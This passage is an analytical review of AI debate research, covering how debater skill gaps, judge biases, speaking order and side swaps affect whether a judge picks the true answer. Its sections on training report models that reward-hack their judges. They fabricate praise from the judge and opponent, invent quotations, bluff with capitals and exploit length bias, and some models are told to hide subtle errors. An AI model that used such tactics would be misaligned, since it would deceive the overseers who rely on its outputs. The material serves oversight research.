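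On that assumption, Claude 2.1 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo in at least 73% of the debates in which Claude 2.1 defended the wrong answer. The judge's mean accuracy was therefore at most 63.5%, and could be that high only if Claude 2.1 won every debate in which it defended the correct answer. The log-odds model with a truth advantage of 1 gives a mean accuracy of about 60%, well below the 76% that AI judges achieved with two copies of GPT-4-Turbo. The difference in strength between the debaters may not explain all of that drop, because judges are also less accurate with two copies of a weak debater than with two copies of a strong one.

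In the fourth pairing, both debaters are GPT-3.5-Turbo, but one wrote a single version of each argument while the other had 16 to choose from. That difference alone let the second debater win at least 54.8% of the debates in which it argued for the wrong answer. Two debaters with the same weights are therefore unequal if one can use more computing power on each argument.

The size of the debater gap also depended on the judge. Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to three judges. In the most lopsided pairing, Claude 2.1's win rate was 86.5% with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 78.7% with Claude 2.1 and 70.5% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, equivalent to leads of about 323, 227 and 151 Elo points. GPT-4-Turbo, the most accurate of the three judges in self-play, thus favored the stronger debater most. The log-odds model assumes that a better judge raises the truth advantage, but here the better judge also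 increased the effect of skill.

However, extra skill helped debaters more when they were honest than when they were lying. Khan and colleagues gave each debater two ratings, C for defending correct answers and I for defending wrong ones. When debater 1 is honest, its chance of winning against debater 2 depends on C₁ − I₂. The gap between a debater's own C and I, which is its truth advantage, was larger for more persuasive debaters.

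Suppose, as an invented example, that a weak debater has C = 0 and I = 0, while a strong one has C = 300 and I = 150. Two weak copies give 50% accuracy and two strong copies give 70%. If the strong debater faces the weak one, the judge is right 85% of the time when the strong debater is honest and 30% when it is lying, for a mean of 57%. Replacing one weak debater with a strong one therefore raises mean accuracy by 7 points but lowers accuracy by 20 points in the debates where the strong debater lies, a drop that would be hidden if a study reported only the mean.

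Kenton and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing correct and wrong answers, based on 512 cross-play debates. If these were spread evenly over the ten possible pairs, each pair would have about 51 debates, or roughly 26 for each assignment of answers. That is enough to fit ratings across all the pairs, but too few to measure accuracy well for any one pair. The debaters made only opening statements, so an honest debater too weak to find a rebuttal was at no special disadvantage.

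(Ratings from the two studies are not on the same scale. Kenton and colleagues use 500 instead of 400 in the Elo formula, so a 100-point lead means a 61% chance of winning on their scale and 64% on Khan and colleagues' scale.)

Arnesen and colleagues report that their fully trained debater beat the version from before self-play training 82.5% of the time. The limits from the table don't apply to this figure, because Arnesen and colleagues count wins differently, and a debater could win that often even if the judge were always right. They hold two debates on each question, with the debaters swapping answers for the second, and a debater wins if the judge's confidence in it, averaged over both debates, is above 50%. Suppose the judge gives the trained debater 90% when it defends the correct answer and 20% when it defends the wrong one. The average is 55%, so the trained debater wins, even though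 the judge was right both times.

All three studies include matches between unequal debaters, but their win rates combine debates in which the stronger side was honest with those in which it was lying. Their direct evidence on how unequal debaters affect accuracy consists of a few lopsided pairings and the limits that follow from them, all from one reading task and from models that Khan and colleagues tested in December 2023. Khan and colleagues could fill part of this gap without running new debates, since they already had to record who defended the correct answer to calculate the ratings C and I. With 291 questions for each assignment of sides, the standard error of each accuracy figure would be at most 3 percentage points.

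### Unequal arguments from equal models

When two copies of a model debate, one can still argue better than the other. Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge chose the wrong answer and recorded one or more causes for each mistake. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly. In 26%, it had not responded adequately to its opponent, and in 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. The honest debater had often failed to use a quotation from the story that clearly supported the correct answer or disproved the liar's claim.

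These mistakes suggest how a gap in skill between debaters would harm judging in this task. The judge depends on the honest debater to find the right passage, and a weaker debater would presumably miss it more often. A stronger dishonest debater would also be better at finding passages that seem to support the wrong answer.

Kenton and colleagues examined 24 mistaken verdicts by Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest judge. Twelve concerned logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error. The honest debater often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not act on it. The other 12 concerned questions that people and models often answer with common falsehoods. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient interpretation. Poor arguments from the honest debater explained only three of the 24 mistakes. The sample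 is small, but it suggests that on reasoning tasks a stronger honest debater may not help much if the judge cannot follow a correct rebuttal.

The debater defending the wrong answer can also be the weaker one. Companies train chat models partly to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that such models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, even when told not to. If a model always conceded, the judge would be perfectly accurate, but the experiment wouldn't show how debate works against a model that keeps lying. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing questions with plausible wrong answers and adjusting their instructions to the debaters. Kenton and colleagues raise the same concern about their own models. Experiments with models that tend to concede may therefore overestimate how accurate judges would be with debaters that lie readily.

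A third difference comes from which answer the model would choose. Arnesen and colleagues asked an early version of their debater to choose which answer to defend, and it chose correctly on 66% of questions. Judges were right in 82.5% of debates on those questions and 65.7% of debates on the rest. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that judges did better when the model's own answer was correct.

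One would expect this if copies argue better for what they believe, but also if some questions are simply harder, because the evidence that misled the model could mislead the judge too. Neither comparison can separate these explanations. Arnesen and colleagues' figures are still somewhat encouraging for debate, because debating helped more on questions where the model had chosen wrongly. On those questions, debate was 3.7 points more accurate than showing the judge two one-sided cases next to each other, compared with 0.3 points where the model had chosen correctly.

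### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare oversight methods. They imagine a judge who accepts whatever answer a model chooses. In a trial on mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be very accurate without overseeing anything. They propose instead measuring how much better a model does by defending the truth than by defending a falsehood.

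Let p_T be the judge's probability for the true answer after hearing the model defend it. Let p_F be the judge's probability for the false answer after hearing the same model defend that instead. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

If p_T is 0.8 and p_F is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. A positive value means the model gains by telling the truth. The two probabilities come from separate debates, so they don't have to add up to 1. They do when identical debaters speak simultaneously, because swapping the answers leaves the judge with the same transcript. The ASD is then the judge's log-odds for the true answer, so it contains the same information as the judge's probability.

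Averaging the ASD over both debaters hides a skill gap between them, even though the gap lowers accuracy. For example, the log-odds model can be given a truth advantage of 1 and a skill gap of 2, with each chance of winning treated as the judge's probability. The stronger debater then gets 0.95 for defending the truth and 0.73 for lying, which gives an ASD of 0.26. The weaker debater gets 0.27 and 0.05, which gives 1.74. The average is 1, the same as for two equal debaters, but mean accuracy falls from 73% to 61%.

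Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a different version in their experiments, based on squared errors, because logarithms become infinite when a probability is zero. Their formula simplifies to

ASD = 2(p_T − p_F).

In the same example, both debaters now have an ASD of 0.44, compared with 0.92 when they are equal. This version reflects the loss of accuracy, but not how much accuracy depends on which debater is honest.

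The example also shows why the ASD is useful. The stronger debater would win 73% of its debates by lying and 95% by telling the truth. If it can choose its answer, honesty still earns it more reward, even though its lies usually fool the judge. A gap between debaters may therefore harm debate less as a way to train honest models than as a way to check a particular answer. This depends on the truth having an advantage and on training finding the more rewarding strategy.

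Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Debate had the highest ASD of the methods they compared. Consultancy did worse than a baseline in which the judge answered alone and the model earned a reward for agreeing with it. They call the experiment small and demonstrative.

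Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that, in debate, models with a higher expected score had a higher ASD, and they take this as support for Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters help the judge. This appears to conflict with the mathematics round-robin, where more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate, but the two experiments measure persuasiveness differently. The expected score depends on how often a model would choose each answer, and one option Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe is to assume that models tend to choose whichever answer earns more. If identical debaters always did so and the truth earned more, the expected score would be log p_T, which rises whenever the ASD rises. The two measures would then increase together even if persuasive skill had no effect on the judge's accuracy.

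## How judges are swayed by things other than evidence

The skill term in the log-odds model covers both abilities that help the judge, such as finding the passage in a story that settles the question, and abilities that win votes without giving the judge any reason to believe the answer. A debate is degraded when its transcript no longer gives the judge checkable reasons to prefer one answer. Judges differ in what they can check, since one may be able to follow a calculation that another cannot.

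Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of giving good arguments. It can happen in a debate that isn't degraded, since a judge may overlook a decisive argument it could have checked. A more careful judge would reach the right answer from that transcript, but care doesn't help if the transcript contains no grounds that the judge can check.

### Style, irrelevance and obfuscation

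Persuasive style can take the place of an argument. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's answer to a puzzle. During the day, a boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a pile, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the different orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters.

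The model answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type some older letters before it arrives. Each set of k letters remaining from the first seven allows k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all sets gives 704. The model added made-up remarks to its answer from an opponent who could find no flaws and a judge who called its logic sound, and it predicted an easy win. The real judge accepted 128. An opponent could have exposed the error with one sentence about letter 9, but this model had no opponent. If both speeches in a debate consist mostly of such assurances, the judge can only compare how confident each side sounds.

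Debaters can also make claims that are true but irrelevant. Suppose the question is whether a blockade strengthened a country's economy compared with its neighbor's. The dishonest debater says that the country lost its supply of tin, and the judge confirms this. But the country responded by smelting iron, and soon produced more iron than it had ever produced bronze, while its neighbor lost most of its toll revenue. Confirming the loss of tin brought the judge no closer to the answer. Such distractions use up the honest debater's turns, as they do in feature debate, and here they also use up the judge's checks.

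An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate. For example, a dishonest debater might defend an unsafe bridge design with a calculation of 100 steps, one of which uses a bad approximation. The honest debater has seen many similar designs fail and correctly expects this one to fail, but can't tell which step is wrong. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the bad one. A judge who thinks each step is 99% likely to be right, and treats the steps as independent, should think the whole calculation is only 37% likely to be right. But a sound calculation of the same length would look just as doubtful, so a judge who rejected all such arguments would reject true conclusions too. Researchers designed prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol, to limit this problem.

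A gap in ability between debaters makes obfuscated arguments more common, because the error only has to be too hard for the opposing debater to find. In the prime-counting debate, Alice's lie worked like an obfuscated argument only because Bob couldn't count primes.

### When the judge can check only a few facts

In a small experiment with fictional worlds, the judge did worse when it could verify a few claims for itself. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to describe three invented continents and prepared 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, both able to read the description, debated each question three times. The judge could not read the description, but it could ask a fact-checker, another copy of the model, whether the text supported particular claims. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater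 won.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, though the experimenter tried this on only 39 debates.

The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began with a true, or nearly true, claim by the honest debater that the fact-checker called false. In one case the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said that it had paid and mentioned no dispute, but the fact-checker answered no. In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then concluded that this debater had the better case.

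A better fact-checker could prevent the first of these failures. The second depends on the judge's reasoning, and a more skilled liar would presumably make more true statements that seem relevant.

In debates without checks, the larger judge was right 98% of the time about worlds it had never read about, so it must have relied on how plausible or coherent each case sounded. That impression favored the truth in these debates, but both debaters were copies of one model, so the liar had no general advantage in writing a plausible case. The experiment doesn't show whether the impression would still favor the truth if the liar were the better writer.

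### Training debaters to persuade a judge

A debater that has only received instructions may stumble on a judge's weaknesses. Training makes a debater much more likely to find them, because it reinforces whatever wins. The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues concern reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model learns from an AI judge's verdicts. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to exploit mistakes in those verdicts instead of learning the task.

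The experimenters trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. A program could check the answers, but the experimenters used its results only to measure progress. They compared three protocols:

- **One turn:** Alice gives a solution and the judge rules on it.
- **Two turns:** Bob criticizes the solution before the judge rules.
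- **Three turns:** Alice also replies to Bob's criticism.

The same model plays Alice and Bob. Bob defends no answer of his own and wins if the judge rejects Alice's. The judge votes eight times on each solution, so if six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

To see whether the judge was still telling right answers from wrong ones, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

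MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. The coefficient is 1 for perfect judgment and about 0 for guessing. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Its coefficient is only 0.40, even though its accuracy is 80%, compared with 75% for accepting every answer.

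With one turn, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell and her own accuracy peaked early, then declined. She used authoritative language, relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. She also wrote comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, as in the puzzle about the letters. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

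Adding Bob limited much of this. The judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and Alice did not develop the same hacking behaviors, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. In one problem, she found the minimum of an expression using a value its variables could never reach. Bob pointed this out within a 100-word limit, and the judge worked through the algebra and ruled against her.

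Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between training without him and training on the answers. The gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they count several solutions to the same problem as independent. They put more weight on the finding that accuracy did not collapse after its peak. Some of that stability could come from slower training, though, since they cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems.

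Bob learned to exploit the judge as well. His usual instructions were to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded, because his reward was higher when the judge rejected Alice's answer. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning, but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

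Length was a more effective trick. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long answers. Self-play did not keep the contest even, because the judge's bias helped Bob's role more than Alice's.

Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting Bob to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers add restrictions like this one. But Bob may need more words to explain a subtle error, which would matter most for an honest debater facing a complicated lie.

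### What happened with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffing and easily swayed the judge. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and used bold type and capital letters.

The third turn helped here. Alice also used capitals and accused Bob of misconduct in her replies, but the judge seemed to return to the mathematical details. Its verdicts were more reliable than with two turns, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the stronger judge and two turns. Adding a reply had not helped with the stronger judge. A right of reply therefore seems most useful when the judge can't see through a bluff alone. Alice must also be able to answer the bluff, which a weaker debater might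 fail to do.

In further runs, the experimenters told both players to mislead the judge. They instructed Alice to solve each problem and then hide a subtle error in her solution, which is close to asking for an obfuscated argument. Her early attempts were crude, and she sometimes revealed the instruction by mistake. As training went on, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly. Bob kept inventing errors, and the weakened judge still believed him.

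Even so, Alice's accuracy peaked at about the same level as when neither player was instructed to mislead. This fits the suggestion from the agent score difference that unreliable verdicts may harm training less than they harm checking a particular answer. However, the result comes from instructions to mislead, which training easily overrode. Kenton and colleagues leave the study of models that have learned to deceive to later work.

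The researchers also tested whether Bob could learn to persuade the judge of the truth, keeping Alice fixed and training Bob with the correct labels. Bob learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent to learn from or too reluctant to change its mind. An honest debater may therefore know the answer and still have trouble winning, even against an opponent that isn't especially skilled.

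### Whether the judge checks the critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines a similar arrangement without training. A proposer writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree with it. The judge sees the whole problem and labels the solution right or wrong. The comparison condition, open consultancy, has no critic.

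The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's uses of a label that were correct with the share of solutions deserving that label that received it. A judge therefore can't score well by accepting everything. The researchers also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict and recorded how often it had done its own checking.

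| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
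| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave its judge simpler instructions, but remained significant. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

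In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at classifying solutions than a judge who saw only the problem and the solution, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two failures, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the disagreement instead of testing it. Because these two differences always occurred together, the results can't show how much each one matters by itself. The successful pairings also used the most capable models.

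*When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describes two programming examples from these experiments. In one, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's code treated a request as impossible only when s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the code. With a critic, who pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case, the judge worked through the case n = 3 and s = 3, where the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the code.

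In the other example, the proposer's code gave the wrong result only for n = 0, and the critic said so. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0, which the code did not have, and confidently dismissed the objection. The transcript contained a decisive point that the judge could have verified by following a few lines of code, so this debate was not degraded. The honest side had already made the right argument, so more skill would probably not have helped. The judge's mistakes on logic puzzles in the 2024 experiments were often of the same kind.

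Later rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the three successful pairings, judges who read the whole debate gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening statement. Kenton and colleagues found a similar two-turn result with their stronger judge, but a reply helped their weakened judge. Rebuttals may not have helped here because the critic was free to agree and was not trained to win, so its opening contained fewer bluffs to answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* limits its claim to verdicts on finished answers, since rebuttals could still be useful in training.

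For unequal debaters, the first condition is more troubling than the second. A critic much weaker than the proposer may be no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, in which case even a careful judge gains little from listening to it.

### What the judge already believes

A judge's prior belief can also affect the verdict without any new evidence. Carro and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments around this effect. About half of their human judges began with a true general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft once existed, and the others with a false one. The debate was then about a more specific question.

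Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, which shows that debate can overcome some false beliefs. Accuracy did not improve with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate judges began ten points lower, which left more room to improve, and their final accuracy was still modest. After debate, 53 of 92 judges were correct, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Confident verdicts were more often correct. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy in a larger pool of human judges rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained.

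Among single AI judges given no instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, which could be due to chance, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed. All three small open models became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several of the larger models were already right more than 85% of the time before the debate, so they had less room to improve than the human judges did.

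Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start with a true or a false general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the false belief, but its accuracy rose only from 4% to 20%. These figures could overstate how firmly a model would hold a belief of its own, since it may keep an instructed belief because it is following instructions.

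Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it started with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it started with the false one. A single advocate drew many judges away from a correct belief that they kept when they heard both sides. Evidence that an AI is highly persuasive on its own therefore doesn't show that it could win for a false answer against an equally capable opponent. That evidence is more relevant when the opponent is so weak that the debate is little more than consultancy.

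## How to tell that skill decided a debate

A judge can withhold a verdict because rhetoric outweighed the evidence only if there is a way to detect that this happened, and one verdict on one debate is usually not enough. In the log-odds model, a judge ends up assigning the correct answer a probability of 27% if the debaters are equally skilled and the wrong answer is easier to defend (t = −1, d = 0), but also if the correct answer is easier to defend and the liar is much more skilled (t = 1, d = −2). To tell these cases apart, someone has to change one feature of the debate and see whether the verdict changes too. That feature could be the speaking order, the side each debater defends, or the claims left in the transcript.

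### Reversing the speaking order

In feature debate, where debaters take turns revealing facts, Kovařík and Carey prove that speaking last never hurts an optimal debater and can help a great deal. Let H be the judge's final belief when the debater who wants a high value speaks last, and L the final belief when the debater who wants a low value does. H is never below L, and any answer between the two is optimal. If both debaters choose answers in that range, whoever speaks last gains the distance between the two answers.

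Suppose the debaters answer L = 0.3 and H = 0.7. If the debater defending 0.7 speaks second, the judge finishes at 0.7 and that debater receives |0.7 − 0.3| − |0.7 − 0.7| = 0.4. In the other order, the judge finishes at 0.3 and the same debater loses 0.4. The true value must be at least 0.2 away from one of these answers, so the judge is wrong by at least that much in at least one order. Kovařík and Carey suggest as a rule of thumb that if reversing the order changes the payoffs substantially, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

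In their extreme case, the judge must decide whether the number of 1s among some features is odd, and expects 1s to be rare. Each time a debater reveals a 1, the judge assumes there are no more and switches from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other, so the last speaker can choose the verdict.

A small order effect is much less informative. In the ten-part conjunction with eight turns each, the judge finishes at 25% in either order, although the claim is true. When the pieces of evidence are independent and both debaters are optimal, the order doesn't affect where the judge finishes, but the judge can still finish far from the truth if the debate ends before the debaters have presented all the evidence.

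The test also fails to detect a debater gap. Let o be the benefit of speaking last, in log-odds. The correct side's log-odds are then t + d + o when it speaks last and t + d − o when it speaks first. The difference is 2o, which doesn't depend on d, so a liar skilled enough to win in both orders passes the test. *When Order Matters* (2026) offers some evidence that order matters less when the gap is large. Two weak models and a strong one took turns in a discussion. The strong model had less influence when it spoke last, but this disadvantage shrank as the capability gap grew. Those models were not arguing assigned sides before a judge, so the result may not apply to debate.

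Kovařík and Carey note that real debates may instead favor the first speaker, whose framing can anchor the judge. In the detective-story experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, human judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories. Some of the 22-point difference could come from the stories themselves.

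How to reverse the order depends on the format. When debaters write simultaneously, an experimenter can show the judge the same speeches in the opposite order, which isolates the judge's bias toward a position on the page. Khan and colleagues did this with every debate they gave to AI judges. They reported that in 25% of cases, GPT-4-Turbo reversed its decision despite being more than 98% confident, so the test is needed even when a judge is confident.

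When debaters speak in turn, the second speech answers the first, so swapping their order would make the transcript incoherent. The experimenter has to run new debates with the other debater opening, as Carro and colleagues did in 2025. This measures the combined effect of the judge's position bias and the second speaker's advantage of having heard the opponent.

### Swapping the sides

In a side swap, the debaters exchange answers and debate the question again. The verdict depended on the debater if the same debater wins both debates, and on the answer if the same answer wins both.

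Researchers already have debaters swap sides, but usually to measure persuasiveness. Khan and colleagues average each debater's win rate over both sides, and Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) use the same average to define persuasiveness in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. This removes the advantage of being assigned the easier answer and leaves the debater's skill. A judge who wants to know which answer is better supported should instead average each answer's win rate over both debaters, so that the difference in their skill cancels out.

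The derivation that follows is this reference's own illustration. Let g be the size of the debater gap. The log-odds for the correct answer are t + g when the stronger debater defends it and t − g when the weaker one does, so their average is

((t + g) + (t − g)) / 2 = t.

With t = 1 and a gap of 2, log-odds of 3 and −1 average to 1, or 73%, the same as for two equal debaters. With t = 0, log-odds of 2 and −2 average to 0, or 50%. The judge doesn't need to know which answer is correct or which debater is stronger, because the calculation works for either answer. But the judge has to average log-odds rather than probabilities. In the first example, the probabilities are 95% and 27%, which average to 61% instead of 73%.

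In that example the stronger debater wins both runs, so a judge who looked only at the winners would correctly conclude that skill decided the debate. But the average still recovers the evidence for the correct answer.

If the judge can only name winners, skill cancels in another way. Suppose that the two runs are independent, given the question and the debaters. When one answer wins both, the odds that it is the correct one are

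e^(t + g) × e^(t − g) = e^(2t).

With t = 1, an answer that wins both runs is therefore correct 88% of the time, however large the gap. A larger gap only makes it rarer for an answer to win both runs.

| Debater gap | Log-odds when the stronger debater is honest | Log-odds when the stronger debater is dishonest | Average | Same answer wins both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (73%) | 61% |
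| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 (73%) | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 (73%) | 29% |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 1 (73%) | 13% |

However, agreement between the runs doesn't prove that evidence decided the debate. With t = 0 and a gap of 2, the same answer wins both runs by luck 21% of the time, and that answer is wrong in half of those cases.

Speaking order can bias the comparison. If the debaters swap answers between runs but keep their places in the speaking order, each answer gets the last word once and the order effect, o, cancels in the average. If the same answer gets the last word in both runs, the average is off by o.

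### When the side swap gives the wrong result

The cancellation requires skill to help a debater equally on both sides. Suppose the stronger debater is better only at lying, perhaps because it is good at inventing distractions, and that this gives it an advantage of 3 units. With t = 1, the log-odds of the correct answer are 1 when it is honest and −2 when it lies. The average is −0.5, which gives the correct answer a probability of only 38%.

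Khan and colleagues' separate ratings for defending correct answers (C) and wrong ones (I) give the general result. The correct side leads by C₁ − I₂ in one run and C₂ − I₁ in the other, and the average is

((C₁ − I₁) + (C₂ − I₂)) / 2.

This is the mean of the two debaters' own truth advantages. Skill that raises C and I by the same amount doesn't change this mean, while skill that mostly raises I lowers it. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, C − I rose with persuasiveness, which is encouraging, but a model that had learned to deceive could show the opposite pattern.

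Swapping sides also doesn't remove the effect of shared beliefs. If both debaters believe the same false answer and argue better for what they believe, that answer has an advantage in both runs.

Averaging two runs also doesn't remove the judge's own errors. A judge who finds the false answer more plausible from the start adds the same bias to each run. Agreement between the runs may therefore show only that the same judge decided both, as the judge's consistency in the 2025 debates about moral dilemmas suggests. If two equal debaters face a judge who repeats every mistake, the second run adds no information, and the answer that wins both is correct 73% of the time, instead of the 88% expected if the judge's errors were independent.

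On some questions the wrong answer is easier to argue. With t = −1 and a gap of 2, the log-odds of the correct answer are 1 (73%) when the stronger debater is honest and −3 when it is dishonest. They average to −1, or 27%. Swapping sides removes the effect of skill, but the averaged verdict is still wrong, because equal debaters would also have misled this judge. It also removes the help that the stronger debater gave the judge when it was honest.

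The average also depends on how the judge reports confidence. Khan and colleagues' human judges could report only values from 5% to 95%, which correspond to log-odds from about −2.9 to 2.9. At a gap of 3, a judge with these limits would report 2.9 instead of 4, and the average would fall from 73% to 62%. An overconfident judge who doubles every log-odds figure would instead raise the average from 73% to 88%. Neither distortion changes the average when t = 0, because the two runs still cancel.

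### Removing what the judge could not check

Swapping the speaking order or the sides doesn't require anyone to examine what the debaters said. A more direct test would keep only the claims that the judge could check, such as a quotation matched to its source or a calculation the judge can repeat, delete everything else, and give the remainder to a fresh judge. If the verdict stays the same, the checkable evidence was enough to support it. If the judge falls back to about 50%, the verdict depended on the deleted claims. If the verdict reverses, the deleted claims had outweighed the checkable evidence.

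Nobody appears to have run this test on finished debates. Khan and colleagues came closest when they compared debates containing only quotations, only arguments, or both. But the debaters wrote new speeches under each rule, so what they chose to present also changed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shortened existing transcripts to compare full debates with opening statements, but it cut later speeches whether or not the judge could check them.

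Deleting a claim is safer than asking the judge to ignore it. Khan and colleagues told their AI judges to trust only verified quotations, but the judges sometimes accepted unverified ones.

Results from human judges in the detective-story experiment indirectly support the idea. Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't show that directing people to physical evidence would have made them more accurate, because the two groups may have differed in ability or read different stories.

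*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) applies a related rule to automated fact-checking. The judge must rate each passage of evidence, and a program accepts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge rated at least one passage as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise the program substitutes "not enough information". The rule catches verdicts for which the judge has no stated grounds, but it doesn't detect when the judge has misread a passage.

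That kind of misreading does occur. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withheld the relevant evidence for 300 claims and supplied only passages written for other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 of the claims, and a judge with 27 billion did so on 21. When verdicts required a quotation accepted by an auditing model, the smaller judge's total fell from 43 to 38, a drop that could be due to chance. With the larger model as auditor, it fell to 25.

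The smaller judge matched the reference label in 27 of its 43 verdicts, so some may have come from what the model already knew. Prior knowledge could also keep a debate verdict the same after deletion. The test therefore needs a control in which a judge sees the question without the debate. If that judge gives the same answer, the unchanged verdict is weak evidence about the transcript's influence.

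Deletion also can't add evidence that neither debater presented. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, when honest debaters lost, it was usually because they had chosen poor quotations, and removing the liar's unsupported prose would not supply the missing passage. Feature debate is the extreme case because every statement in it is true and checkable. There is nothing to delete, and the liar still wins the eight-turn conjunction.

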